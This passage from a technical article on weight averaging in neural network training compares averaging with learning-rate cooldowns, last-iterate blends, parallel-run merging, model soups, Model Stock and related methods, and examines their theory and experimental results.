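The two explanations overlap. If predictions are linear in the weights, F is zero, and averaging weights is the same as averaging predictions. With squared loss, such a model also has a quadratic training loss, so its weight average converges to the minimum. For a neural network, the ensemble argument assumes only that the checkpoints are close together. It doesn't explain why the average should beat a network trained separately with a decaying learning rate, and nobody tested the argument on the scattered checkpoints of the fixed-rate run.

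### A test with a known centre

If a classifier should give the same answer when an image is turned by 90 degrees, we know something about where the centre should be. When SGD trains the classifier on randomly rotated images, the loss has a matching symmetry in the weights. Huang and colleagues split the weights into a part that respects this symmetry and a part that violates it, and assume that the violating part is zero at the minimum. If the iterates have a single stationary distribution around that minimum, symmetry makes the mean of the violating part zero too. Averaging the weights should therefore make the network's answers more consistent under rotation.

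They model the end of training as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with noise that matches the curvature (C = A). In directions where the window is long enough, averaging then divides the total excess loss by about

½εT × average curvature.

For very wide networks, they also derived conditions under which the symmetry violation shrinks by a larger factor than the loss as a whole. They found the predicted improvement in experiments on five image data sets and seven models, including a vision transformer.

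This result supports the idea that averaging moves weights towards a centre, but it can't show whether that centre is the stationary mean or the minimum, because symmetry puts both in the same place along these directions. The ensemble explanation also predicts the result, because large ensembles trained on rotated data become symmetric too.

The assumption C = A is doubtful for a network that fits its training labels well. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The squared gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output before it is converted to a probability is 0.0001, while the curvature is 0.0099. The two would match on average if the label contradicted the network's prediction in one of every hundred such cases. If the labels always agree with the predictions, the noise can be far weaker than the formula assumes, which can change how much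 each direction contributes to the total improvement.

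## What happens when training is still making progress, as in language-model pretraining?

The centre of the fluctuations usually moves during the pretraining of a large language model, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word fragment (token) in a huge text collection. Training stops when the budget runs out, well before the loss reaches a minimum. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) fitted the curve 1.88 + 41.5/√(t + 3076), where t is the step, to the falling loss of a model with 2 billion weights. By this curve, the loss was still about 0.2 above its limit when the run ended after 38,147 steps, and another thousand steps would have lowered it by about 0.0025. A model with 500 million weights, trained on 1,000 tokens per weight, still ended about 0.06 above its limit.

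A uniform average in such a run mixes the newest weights with older ones that training has already improved on.

### A valley with a sloping floor

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, picture the pretraining loss as a steep-sided valley with a river along its floor. Gradient noise makes the weights bounce between the hillsides, while the gentle slope of the floor carries them downstream. The loss is the sum of the river's height and the weights' height above it. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream faster but also makes them bounce higher, which hides the progress.

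This picture explains the loss curve of a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then drops quickly in a cooldown. The loss stays high during the constant phase, falls sharply during the cooldown, and often ends lower than with a learning rate that declines throughout. According to Wen and colleagues, the weights are already moving downstream during the constant phase, and the cooldown brings them down to the river.

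They formally define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the direction of least curvature. They assume that all other directions are much more sharply curved and that the river turns slowly, and prove that under these assumptions SGD bounces around the river while moving along it. They also measured the loss on straight lines between checkpoints of language models. The loss dips in the middle between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would between opposite hillsides, but falls steadily from the older checkpoint to the newer one when both come from the cooldown.

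They suggest that the valley comes from the text itself. In a toy model that predicts each word from the previous one, highly predictable words shape the river and uncertain ones create the hillsides.

The assumption that only one direction among billions is flat is a strong one, because real networks have curvatures of many sizes. Averaging doesn't need such a clean division. Over a window of T steps, directions with curvature well above 1/(εT) behave like hillsides, and those with curvature well below it behave like the floor. The same direction can therefore change from floor to hillside as the window gets longer.

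### Lag against noise

How long should the window be if the centre moves? Take the steep direction of the earlier example, with λ = 1, ε = 0.1, S = 10 and c = 1, where a long average has a noise variance of 0.1/T. Suppose that the valley bends, so that its lowest point in this direction shifts by v per step. The iterates in the window are T/2 steps old on average, so their average lags by about vT/2. Its mean squared error is

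v²T²/4 + 0.1/T.

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best window,

T = (0.2/v²)^(1/3),

which is about 1,260 steps for v = 0.00001.

| Window | Lag | Squared lag | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last iterate only | – | – | 0.00526 | 0.00526 |
| 300 steps | 0.0015 | 0.000002 | 0.00033 | 0.00034 |
| 1,260 steps | 0.0063 | 0.00004 | 0.00008 | 0.00012 |
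| 5,000 steps | 0.025 | 0.00063 | 0.00002 | 0.00065 |
| 20,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.01 |

The best window reduces the error 44-fold. With a window longer than about 14,500 steps, the average is worse than the last iterate. The last iterate also lags behind the centre, but only by 1/(ελ) = 10 steps, which makes no visible difference here. If the centre moved eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long. Tail averaging helps only if the tail is short enough, because older iterates in the window add to the lag.

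Lag along the river raises the loss in proportion to the distance rather than to its square. If the river drops by r per step, lag adds about rT/2 to the loss of an average over T steps. With k steep directions like the one above, the remaining noise adds 0.05k/T, so the best window is √(0.1k/r). For example, suppose the river falls at the final rate of Defazio's curve, r = 0.0000025, and there are 40 steep directions. The best window is then about 1,265 steps, and noise and lag together add about 0.003 to the loss, compared with 0.105 for the last iterate.

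### How averaging resembles a cooldown

Averaging and lowering the learning rate both suppress noise, and under one assumption they lead to exactly the same weights. Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, assume that the gradient of each minibatch hardly changes over the last k steps. The last iterate is then the starting point minus ε times the sum of k gradients. Gradient i affects only the iterates from step i onward, so it enters the average of the k iterates with a factor of (k + 1 − i)/k, exactly as if the learning rate had fallen linearly.

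They also work out the equivalent schedule for two other averages. At every step, an exponential average gives the newest iterate a weight of δ and multiplies the weights of all older iterates by 1 − δ.

| Average | Equivalent learning rate at step i of the last k |
|---|---|
| Uniform, over k iterates | ε(k + 1 − i)/k |
| Two iterates, k steps apart | ε/2 |
| Exponential | ε[1 − (1 − δ)^(k−i)] |

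The rule can also turn any learning-rate schedule that never rises into a matching set of averaging weights. Each iterate's weight is the drop in the equivalent learning rate at that point, as a fraction of ε. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) describes two applications to language models: Hägele and colleagues (2024) showed that SWA can replace a cooldown, and Tian and colleagues (2026) imitate decay with a weighted merge of checkpoints from a constant-rate run.

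Sandler and colleagues tested the equivalence on a ResNet-34 image classifier trained on ImageNet with SGD and momentum. They trained branches from the main run with the equivalent schedule, and each branch's accuracy closely matched that of the average, although the weights differed. The assumption behind the proof held only loosely. Over 1,000 steps, the size of a fixed minibatch's gradient stayed within 5% of its original value, but the gradient turned by as much as about 60 degrees from its original direction (a cosine of about 0.5).

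Along a river with a steady slope, gradients barely change and the equivalence is nearly exact. Averaging over T steps and a linear cooldown of T steps both give up half of the progress in those steps. In steep directions, however, the gradient changes within a few steps. There a linear cooldown leaves a variance of about

(√π/4)(c/S)√(ε/(λ³T)),

which falls as 1/√T, while the variance of the average falls as 1/T. In the example, a cooldown over 1,260 steps leaves about 0.0004, five times as much as the average.

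So in a straight quadratic valley, averaging beats a linear cooldown of the same length. This example omits some advantages of a cooldown. If the river bends, a cooldown can follow it, whereas an average of weights from around the bend lies up on the hillside. During a cooldown, SGD also computes its last gradients close to the final weights, while averaging relies on the loss being bowl-shaped across the whole cloud. But averaging doesn't change the training run, so SGD can continue at the full learning rate afterwards.

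The cooldown's advantages may help explain why Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging can't fully replace decay. Averaged weights from a run without decay scored worse than a decayed run on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied widely. None of the tasks was language-model pretraining. Averaging on top of a decaying schedule still reduced the computing time needed to reach the targets on all tasks from 636 GPU-hours to 548 with uniform averages and 540 with exponential ones.

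### Blending the average with the last iterate

If lag makes a full average too old and noise makes the last iterate too erratic, a point between them may be better than either. Ousherovitch and Wang return

(1 − α) × last iterate + α × uniform average of the last K checkpoints,

with α between 0 and 1. They assume a quadratic loss over the short final stretch of training. Let m be the mean of the last iterate minus θ*, and let b be the mean of the last iterate minus the mean of the checkpoint average. Let e be the random error of the last iterate and q the random error of the average minus e. The error of the blend is then

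(m − αb) + (e + αq).

The first bracket is the same in every run and the second is random. Squaring them, weighting by the Hessian A and averaging over runs gives the expected excess loss:

R(α) = R(0) + α(lag − noise) + (α²/2)(bᵀAb + E[qᵀAq]),

with lag = −mᵀAb and noise = −E[eᵀAq].

While training is making progress, b points towards the minimum and m points away from it, so the lag term is positive. The noise term measures how much random error the first bit of averaging removes. A little averaging helps if the noise term is larger than the lag term, and the best α is

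(noise − lag) / (bᵀAb + E[qᵀAq]),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. Without drift and with independent checkpoints, the noise term equals E[qᵀAq], so the best α is 1 and the formula recovers the plain average. Drift reduces the numerator and increases the denominator.

They tested this with NanoChat, a compact open-source program for training language models. The smaller model had 12 layers and 286 million weights, and trained for 3,000 steps. The standard recipe lowers the learning rate to 5% of its peak. They saved eight checkpoints over the last 224 steps, repeated each run with five different data orders, and measured the loss in bits per byte of unseen text.

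With the standard cooldown, the uniform average had a loss 0.00073 higher than the last iterate, while a blend with α = 0.40 had a loss 0.00079 lower. Later runs stopped the cooldown earlier, at 10% or 15% of the peak learning rate. The table gives the change in loss relative to the last iterate of the standard recipe, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Final learning rate | Last iterate | Blend, α = 0.55 | Blend, best α |
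|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of peak | 0 | −0.00071 | −0.00079 (α = 0.40) |
| 10% of peak | +0.00092 | −0.00120 | −0.00120 (α = 0.55) |
| 15% of peak | +0.00376 | −0.00156 | −0.00179 (α = 0.70) |

Raising the final rate makes the last iterate worse but improves the blend. For the α = 0.55 blend, the improvement from 5% to 10% is within the uncertainty, but the improvement from 5% to 15% exceeds it. The best α also rises, because higher rates leave more noise to remove. The same pattern appeared, with smaller effects, when AdamW (a version of Adam) trained all the weights instead of only some, with Muon training the rest.

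R(α) is a parabola with its lowest point at the best α, so the uniform average beats the last iterate only if the best α exceeds one half. This is why the uniform average failed at a final rate of 5%. At a final rate of 10%, the best α is 0.55, and the predicted gain from the uniform average is about 0.0007. Ousherovitch and Wang measured a gain of 0.00068 in a separate set of runs.

They also derive the preference for a higher learning rate by considering a single step. The blend of the points before and after the step is the starting point minus (1 − α/2)ε times the gradient, so the best ε is 1/(1 − α/2) times as large as without blending. But this higher rate only brings the blend to the point that the best step without blending would reach. Averaging gives an improvement only over several steps, where it removes noise more efficiently than a lower rate does.

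Blending only the matrices inside the layers, which make up 30% of all weights, gave 95% of the improvement at a final rate of 10%. Using α = 0.65 for these matrices and leaving the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) unaveraged did slightly better than using one α for all the weights. The balance of lag and noise therefore seems to differ between parts of the network, although these parts also had different learning rates.

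The small runs used only about 98 million tokens, a third of a token per weight, so the centre was probably moving faster than at the end of a normal pretraining run. In a longer test of a 22-layer model over 10,172 steps, combining α = 0.7 with a final rate of 15% reduced the loss by only 0.09%, from 0.72024 to 0.71958, though the loss improved in all three repetitions. The test changed both the schedule and the averaging, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

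### Larger language models

ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of weight averaging at a much larger scale, mostly on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. At a constant learning rate, averaging improved benchmark scores at every size shown. The researchers then split a run after 1.4 trillion tokens, keeping the constant rate for another 250 billion tokens in one branch and using a cooldown in the other. Averages from the constant-rate branch performed clearly better than the cooldown branch at first and about the same later.

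They conclude that averaging can match a cooldown at any point in training. This is more favourable to averaging than the result of Ajroldi and colleagues, but ByteDance decayed the learning rate only over the last 15% of training, while Ajroldi and colleagues decayed it throughout. ByteDance also tested one model size and compared benchmark scores rather than the loss.

Early in training, after 204 billion tokens, averaging over long windows, with checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart, gave a worse model than not averaging. A fast-moving centre would have this effect. Later in training, the choice of spacing made less difference. The best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for a model that uses 1.3 billion of its 13 billion weights per token, and about 80 billion tokens for one that uses 10 billion of its 100 billion.

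When another stage of training started from averaged weights, the loss was lower at first, but the advantage soon disappeared. This fits the stationary picture, because SGD restores the noise in steep directions within a few relaxation times.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, go beyond the average instead of blending it with the last iterate. They compute a series of overlapping uniform averages, find the main direction in which the averages move, and continue along it until the validation loss stops improving. With GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 124 million to 2 billion weights, this gave a lower loss than plain averaging throughout the later part of training. The advantage of plain averaging faded as the learning rate fell.

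Part of this gain could come from removing lag. If the centre moves at constant speed, the endpoint of a straight line fitted to the T iterates has no lag, but it has four times the variance of their average. In the earlier example with v = 0.00001, a line fitted to 10,000 steps would have an error of 0.00004, a third of the best average's error.

Zhou and colleagues instead interpret the averages as showing the river itself. A single direction accounted for more than 94% of the variance over five successive averages, and they argue that smoothing a random walk would not produce this. But it would, because each average shares seven of its eight checkpoints with the next. If the checkpoints followed a random walk with equal, mutually perpendicular steps, one direction would account for about 96% of the variance of five such averages. The drop in loss along the extrapolated line is much better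 evidence of a downhill direction.

For the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, the same average benchmark score was used to choose how far to extrapolate and to report the gain. This makes the gain look larger than it would on new benchmarks.

A released model also uses a plain average. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens and placed the preferred data late in training. A full cooldown would have given those data little influence, so the researchers restarted from a late checkpoint, held the learning rate constant at about 4% of its value at the start of the second training phase, and equally averaged six checkpoints, typically 100 steps apart.

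| Work and model | Compared with | Score before → after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, 1.3 of 13 billion weights | Unaveraged model, constant rate | 31.1 → 36.6 (programming) |
| *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, 10 of 100 billion weights | Unaveraged model, constant rate | 54.3 → 61.6 (programming) |
| Zhou and colleagues, Pythia-12B | Last checkpoint | 56.88 → 57.07; 57.47 with extrapolation |
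| Luo and colleagues, constant rate | Last checkpoint | 57.12 → 57.81 |
| Luo and colleagues, decaying rate | Last checkpoint | 57.17 → 57.18 |
| Luo and colleagues, decaying rate, shuffled data | Last checkpoint | 55.99 → 55.57 |

Luo and colleagues' results show the same dependence on the schedule within one project. Averaging helped when the learning rate was constant, and made no difference or did harm when it was falling. Their released model beat the ordinary decayed run by 0.64 points, but they had selected it as the best of several variants on the same benchmarks.

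### Equal or unequal weights?

Giving newer checkpoints more weight reduces lag but increases noise. In the one-dimensional example, an exponential average with δ = 2/T has an average age of T/2 steps and a noise variance of 0.1/T. A uniform average over T steps has the same age and variance, so the two are equally good at every length. Weights that rise linearly from the oldest iterate to the newest have an average age of T/3 and a noise variance of 0.133/T. When each average uses its best window, linear weights give an error about 7.5% lower than uniform weights, but this matters much less than choosing the right length.

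The experiments mostly agree with this:

- *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* found linear weights best early in training, when the centre moves fast, and hardly any difference later.
- In Ousherovitch and Wang's runs with a final rate of 10%, their blend gained 0.00207 bits per byte, the best exponential average of the same checkpoints 0.00191, and the uniform average 0.00068. A uniform average over a window about twice as long was worse than the last iterate.
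- Zhou and colleagues got the lowest loss for a small GPT-2 with uniform weights.

The last comparison changes both the type of average and its length. Exponential averages that give the newest checkpoint a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 correspond to uniform windows of about 19 and 9 checkpoints, while the uniform average covered 8. The average with a weight of 0.1 may have done worse only because it gave too much weight to old checkpoints.

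### Using the average during training

All of these methods leave SGD (or Adam) unaware of the average. Defazio's method feeds it back into training. The optimizer moves a point z, and x is a running average of z over nearly the whole run. But it computes each gradient at

y = (1 − β)z + βx,

with β around 0.9, so at a point much closer to the average than to z. The learning rate needs no cooldown, and x is the finished model at any time. Defazio reports that without this feedback, averaging over the whole run works extremely badly.

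The baseline was AdamW with a carefully tuned linear decay. At 1,000 tokens per weight, the method brought a model with 120 million weights to the same loss in 31% less training time. At 100 tokens per weight, it was slightly ahead for models of up to 1 billion weights but not for 2 billion. At 20 tokens per weight, it was slightly behind for the larger models. The method also changes the momentum, the weight decay and the rule for the step size, so the gain may not come from averaging alone.

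In a 200-billion-token run, equal averaging weights were slightly better for the first 30 billion tokens, and linearly rising weights were clearly better after that. The averaging window grows with the run, so with equal weights the average would lag the current model by half the run so far. Linear weights reduce that lag to a third.

Averaging also shrinks the weights. In networks with normalization layers, weight decay (a steady pull towards zero) keeps the iterates near the surface of a sphere, and their average lies inside it. Defazio found that the average had about half the usual length. Normalization makes gradients larger when weights are smaller, so the effective learning rate drifts upwards during training. Dividing the step size by the size of the gradient corrects this. A plain average taken after training doesn't need the correction, because no further steps depend on it.

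## Can separately trained models be averaged as samples around one centre?

A uniform average of one run's iterates improves slowly along flat directions, where successive iterates are strongly correlated. Averaging separate runs can avoid this problem. If k runs use independent minibatches and reach the same stationary distribution, their last iterates are k independent draws from it. The average of these draws has covariance Σ/k, so its variance is k times smaller than that of a single draw in every direction, steep or flat. Adding runs does not reduce the gap between the stationary mean and the minimum.

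In practice, runs often branch off from a shared checkpoint, and they become independent only as they forget it. Suppose the checkpoint is itself a stationary iterate. With ρ = 1 − ελ, the average of k runs after n steps still has a fraction

ρ^(2n) + (1 − ρ^(2n))/k

of a single iterate's variance. For ten runs in the earlier two-direction example (λ = 1 and 0.01, ε = 0.1), this gives:

| Steps after the split | Variance left, steep | Variance left, flat |
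|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 98% |
| 100 | 10% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 12% |

So correlations still have to fade, but they fade in all ten runs at the same time, which makes parallel runs faster. They don't reduce computation, because ten runs of 2,000 steps take 20,000 steps in total, and in the flat direction their average is about as precise as the average of 19,000 iterates from one run. Either average leaves 10% of the variance.

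### Parallel runs from one checkpoint

*Stochastic Weight Averaging in Parallel* (Gupta, Serrano and DeCoste, 2020) bases its method, SWAP, on this argument and takes the stationary distribution from Mandt and colleagues. SWAP first trains one model quickly with large minibatches and stops before it fits the training data perfectly. Several workers then continue training from that model independently, with smaller minibatches, a lower learning rate and a different data order for each worker. Finally, SWAP averages the workers' weights and recomputes the batch-normalization statistics.

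| Data | Small minibatches only | Large minibatches only | SWAP, before → after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.24% in 254 s | 94.77% in 133 s | 94.70 → 95.23% in 169 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.01% in 574 s | 75.84% in 116 s | 75.74 → 78.18% in 125 s |
| ImageNet | 76.14% in 235 min | 75.86% in 127 min | 75.96 → 76.19% in 157 min |

SWAP matched or beat small-minibatch training in much less time, but used more processors. On CIFAR-100, it ran on eight GPUs for 125 seconds, about 1,000 GPU-seconds, while the small-minibatch run took 574 seconds on one GPU.

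A comparison by Gupta and colleagues tests the sampling argument fairly directly. They interrupted large-minibatch training on CIFAR-100 at the same accuracy for both methods, then averaged eight models taken either from one continuing run or from eight parallel workers. The sequential average reached 78.12% in 398 seconds and the parallel average 78.18% in 125 seconds. The theory predicts this similarity in accuracy. However, the workers' learning rate followed a schedule instead of staying fixed, so they weren't strictly sampling from a stationary distribution.

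Gupta and colleagues also found that late in training the direction of descent was nearly perpendicular to the direction towards the final average. A stretched valley has this effect even without minibatch noise. In the two-direction example, at a typical distance from the minimum, the downhill direction is about 79 degrees away from the direction to the minimum, because descent is mostly down the steep wall while most of the distance lies along the flat direction.

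### Two good networks with a bad average

The argument for averaging fails if the runs settle around different centres. Networks have many equivalent centres, because reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged.

Two hidden units are enough to show the problem. Let a network compute

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x),

and train it to return |x| for inputs of 1 and −1. The weights (1, −1) do this perfectly, with the first unit handling positive inputs and the second negative ones. The weights (−1, 1) do it equally well with the roles exchanged. Their midpoint is (0, 0), and that network returns 0 for every input. With the loss ½(f(x) − |x|)², both solutions have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of ½. If we swap the two units of the second network before averaging, the networks are identical and so is their average.

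A layer's ten hidden units can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's output. If the units' starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, all these orderings are equally likely at the end of training. The average over many random starts therefore converges to a network whose hidden units are identical within each layer, which is usually useless. The straight line between two reordered copies of one trained network also tends to cross a high loss barrier, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024).

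### Testing the straight line between two models

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained two copies of a network with different data orders and random image changes, then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two endpoints, and counted anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

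Starting both copies from the same random weights was not enough. Only a small network for handwritten digits passed. For the larger image classifiers, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. The copies passed if they shared the early part of training:

| Network | Shared training needed to pass on test data |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
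| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

Frankle and colleagues also gave the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length run after the split, and the barriers were the same. The result for these networks therefore can't be explained by a later split leaving the copies less time to drift apart. For Inception-v3, the barrier in *training* error never fell below the threshold in the range they tested, although the barrier in test error did.

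Language models behave similarly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a weight average of two separately pretrained models scored 35.4% over three benchmarks, close to random guessing, while single models scored 56 to 59%. When the runs instead continued pretraining from an existing model, weight averages slightly outperformed ensembles.

Reordering the units can sometimes repair a bad average. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) traces the idea to Entezari and colleagues (2022), who conjectured that a suitable reordering usually removes the barrier between two SGD solutions. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives algorithms for finding such a reordering. These algorithms removed the barrier between large ResNets but not between narrow networks.

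In very wide networks, reordering neurons may be unnecessary. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), Ito, Yamada and colleagues widened small image classifiers 16- or 32-fold and averaged independently trained pairs without reordering. The averaged networks' accuracy was only 0.5 to 2.7 points below the originals', but their loss was too high until their outputs were rescaled.

The two networks could produce this result without surrounding a common minimum. For example, in a network with one hidden layer, one solution might use only the first half of the units and the other only the second half. Averaging halves each solution's incoming and outgoing weights, so each contributes a quarter of its original output. The result is half the mean of the two outputs, which gives the same labels as an ensemble but with less confidence. Ito and colleagues found approximately this pattern in every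 layer. The absence of an accuracy barrier on the line between two networks therefore shows that averaging them is safe, but they may still have separate centres.

### Fine-tuned models with different settings

Fine-tuning starts every run from the same pretrained weights, so the runs are much more likely to end up in the same basin. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet, varying the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and data augmentation. They compared a uniform soup, which averages all 72 models, with a greedy soup. The greedy soup starts with the best model on held-out data and goes down the ranking, keeping a model only if it doesn't lower the accuracy of the average.

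| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup, 72 models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup, 5 models | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of predictions | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The 72 models probably aren't draws from one distribution. If they were, averaging all of them should leave about a fourteenth of the variance that averaging five leaves. Selecting the best five would hardly reduce that gap, since in high dimensions practically all draws are equally far from the centre. But the greedy soup, which averaged five, was more than a percentage point better on ImageNet than the average of all 72. Different learning rates change how widely the samples spread and can move their mean, while label smoothing and augmentation change the loss itself. Wortsman and colleagues also found barriers between some models,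 mainly those with high learning rates. The greedy soup tended to leave these models out because they were less accurate.

The ranking reverses on the shifted test sets, which contain sketches, unusual viewpoints and other images unlike those in ImageNet. The best target for averaging therefore depends on the test data.

### A thin shell around a common centre

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 50 times with the same settings, changing only the random seed. In each layer, the 50 weight vectors, measured from the pretrained weights, had almost the same length, and the angle between any two was almost the same. Such vectors lie on a thin shell around their mean, and their deviations from that mean are nearly perpendicular to each other.

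The true centre is the mean of infinitely many runs, so Jang and colleagues approximated it with the average of all 50 models. That average includes the models whose distances they measured, which makes those distances slightly too small. If V is the total variance of one model, the squared distance between an average of N of the models and the average of all 50 should be V(1/N − 1/50). The table compares this prediction with their measurements, with V estimated from the single models. It also gives the accuracy we would expect if the shortfall were proportional to V/N, with that relation fitted to the first and last rows.

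| Models averaged | Distance: measured | Distance: predicted | Accuracy: measured | Accuracy: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.133 | fitted | 79.72% | fitted |
| 2 | 9.192 | 9.191 | 80.24% | 80.16% |
| 3 | 7.439 | 7.426 | 80.35% | 80.31% |
| 5 | 5.633 | 5.628 | 80.47% | 80.43% |
| 50 | 0 by definition | 0 | 80.59% | fitted |

The distances match almost perfectly, and the accuracies are close. By the same calculation, the stand-in is about 1.9 from the true centre, 14% of a single model's distance. Jang and colleagues also added Gaussian noise, scaled to match each layer's spread, to the stand-in. The resulting networks were roughly as accurate as fine-tuned or averaged models at the same distance.

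This is the best evidence that separately trained models can behave like samples around one centre, but it is weaker evidence for the theory of Mandt and colleagues. Independent draws from many high-dimensional distributions lie on a thin shell, whether or not the distributions are Gaussian. The same regularities appeared after every epoch, while the weights were still moving, so they don't require a stationary distribution. Most of these runs used AdamW, whose centre can differ from the minimum even for a quadratic loss. The centre shared by the 50 runs is the mean outcome of a given training recipe.

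That mean may also explain much of the benefit of combining models trained with different settings. Jang and colleagues interpolated between pairs of such models from a greedy soup, which improved accuracy. When they replaced each model with an average of 20 models trained with the same settings but different seeds, interpolating between the averages gave no improvement. This suggests that the original gain came mostly from reducing noise.

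### Estimating the centre from two models

Fifty runs are expensive, so Model Stock also uses the pretrained weights. Take them as the origin. Let l be the length of each fine-tuned vector, φ the angle between any two, and m the vector to the centre. The product of two different fine-tuned vectors is l² cos φ, and averaging over many pairs gives

|m|² = l² cos φ and V = l²(1 − cos φ).

A wide angle thus means that much of the movement away from the pretrained weights is noise.

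Now look for the point closest to m on the line from the pretrained weights to the average of N models. It lies at a fraction t of the way, with

t = |m|² / (|m|² + V/N) = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ).

For two models, t is 2cos φ/(1 + cos φ). At an angle of 60 degrees, t is ⅔, so the estimate is two thirds averaged weights and one third pretrained weights. Model Stock computes t separately for each layer, without using validation data.

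Applying the formula once after training reduced the distance for the average of two models from 9.19 to 7.62, about the same as for an average of three. ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.1 point, as we would expect from the table above. For averages of more models, the distance still fell, but accuracy stayed the same to one decimal place.

On the shifted test sets, the two-model average gained 2.6 points to reach 50.4%, while the average of all 50 models scored only 48.85%. Since the 50-model average is closer to the centre, the two-model average's gain must come from being closer to the pretrained weights, which retain abilities that fine-tuning on ImageNet weakens.

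The main version of Model Stock merges two runs after every epoch and continues training from the result. With strong augmentation, it reached 81.19% on ImageNet, slightly above the greedy soup of Wortsman and colleagues. With a simpler recipe, it reached 79.89%, below the 80.42% of a greedy soup drawn from 48 models. Because each merge affects later training, these scores don't measure how well the formula estimates a fixed centre.

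### Is this Stein's paradox?

Pulling an average towards a fixed point resembles a famous result in statistics. As *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) summarizes it, Stein showed that when we estimate three or more parameters together, some combined estimator has a lower expected squared error than estimating each one separately, even if the separate estimates are unbiased. The James–Stein estimator achieves this by shrinking the estimates towards zero. If the sample mean x̄ has independent normal errors of variance s² in each of d dimensions, the estimator is

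[1 − (d − 2)s²/|x̄|²] x̄.

Shrinkage improves the estimate because noise in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true mean, so it almost always makes the sample mean too long, with |x̄|² close to |m|² + V/N. The total noise ds² is V/N, and substituting both into the bracket gives approximately |m|²/(|m|² + V/N), which is Model Stock's t. The two methods therefore apply nearly the same shrinkage in high dimensions, although Model Stock estimates the noise from the angle between models instead of assuming that s² is known.

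The similarity holds only for squared distance, and reducing squared distance can raise the loss. Suppose half the weights of a layer behave like the steep direction of the earlier example and half like the flat one, and every weight of the centre is 1 away from its pretrained value. For two models, t is 0.89. The pull reduces the mean squared distance by 11% but more than triples the excess loss above the centre, because it reduces noise in the flat weights but moves the steep ones away from their minimum. Computing t for each layer helps only if curvature and noise are fairly uniform within layers.

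Stein's result also concerns the total error. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) notes that it generally does not guarantee an improvement for any specific parameter. The result holds even when the fixed point is a poor choice, though the gain is then small. The pretrained weights, by contrast, are useful on their own, as results on the shifted test sets show.

### Branches of one language model

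*Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of averaging to the mid-training of language models, a stage after pretraining that uses more specialized data. Its main model has 7.9 billion weights and uses 1.3 billion per token. Several branches start from one checkpoint and differ in data order, learning rate, minibatch size, schedule or optimizer. A branch qualifies if its training loss stays within 1% of the baseline's. The method averages the K checkpoints with the lowest validation loss in each branch, then takes a uniform average of the N results.

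For a quadratic loss, and with similar, independent branches, they split the expected excess loss into

bias + V_within/(N K_eff) + V_between/N.

K_eff is the number of independent checkpoints equivalent to the K correlated ones. V_between comes from randomness that persists throughout a branch, so averaging within the branch can't remove it. This would happen in directions whose relaxation time is longer than the branch.

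| Method | Same total tokens | Full-length branches |
|---|---|---|
| Best average within one branch | 68.55 | – |
| Average of final checkpoints | 68.43 | 68.67 |
| Trajectory Soup | 68.72 | 68.96 |

The scores are averages over many benchmarks. Dividing the same total number of tokens between branches gained 0.17 points. Using three full-length branches gained 0.41 points but took three times as much training. Each score is also the best of several configurations, and Trajectory Soup has more settings to choose from. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the gains over the single-branch average were 0.28 and 0.41 points. The gain was positive in all four comparisons, but its size for the same amount of training is uncertain.

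Further tests by Huang, Tian and colleagues bear on how to average:

- Equal weights scored 68.96, and three schemes that weighted checkpoints by rank scored 68.80 to 68.89.
- Averaging every checkpoint without selection scored 68.60. This fits a centre that is still moving, or checkpoints of unequal quality, better than draws from one stationary distribution.
- The best score rose from 68.79 with two branches to 69.08 with five, with smaller gains from each additional branch.
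- Pairs of branches that had moved in less similar directions gained more from averaging, with a correlation of −0.80. Wortsman and colleagues had found the same for fine-tuned models. The five branches form only ten pairs, which aren't independent of one another.

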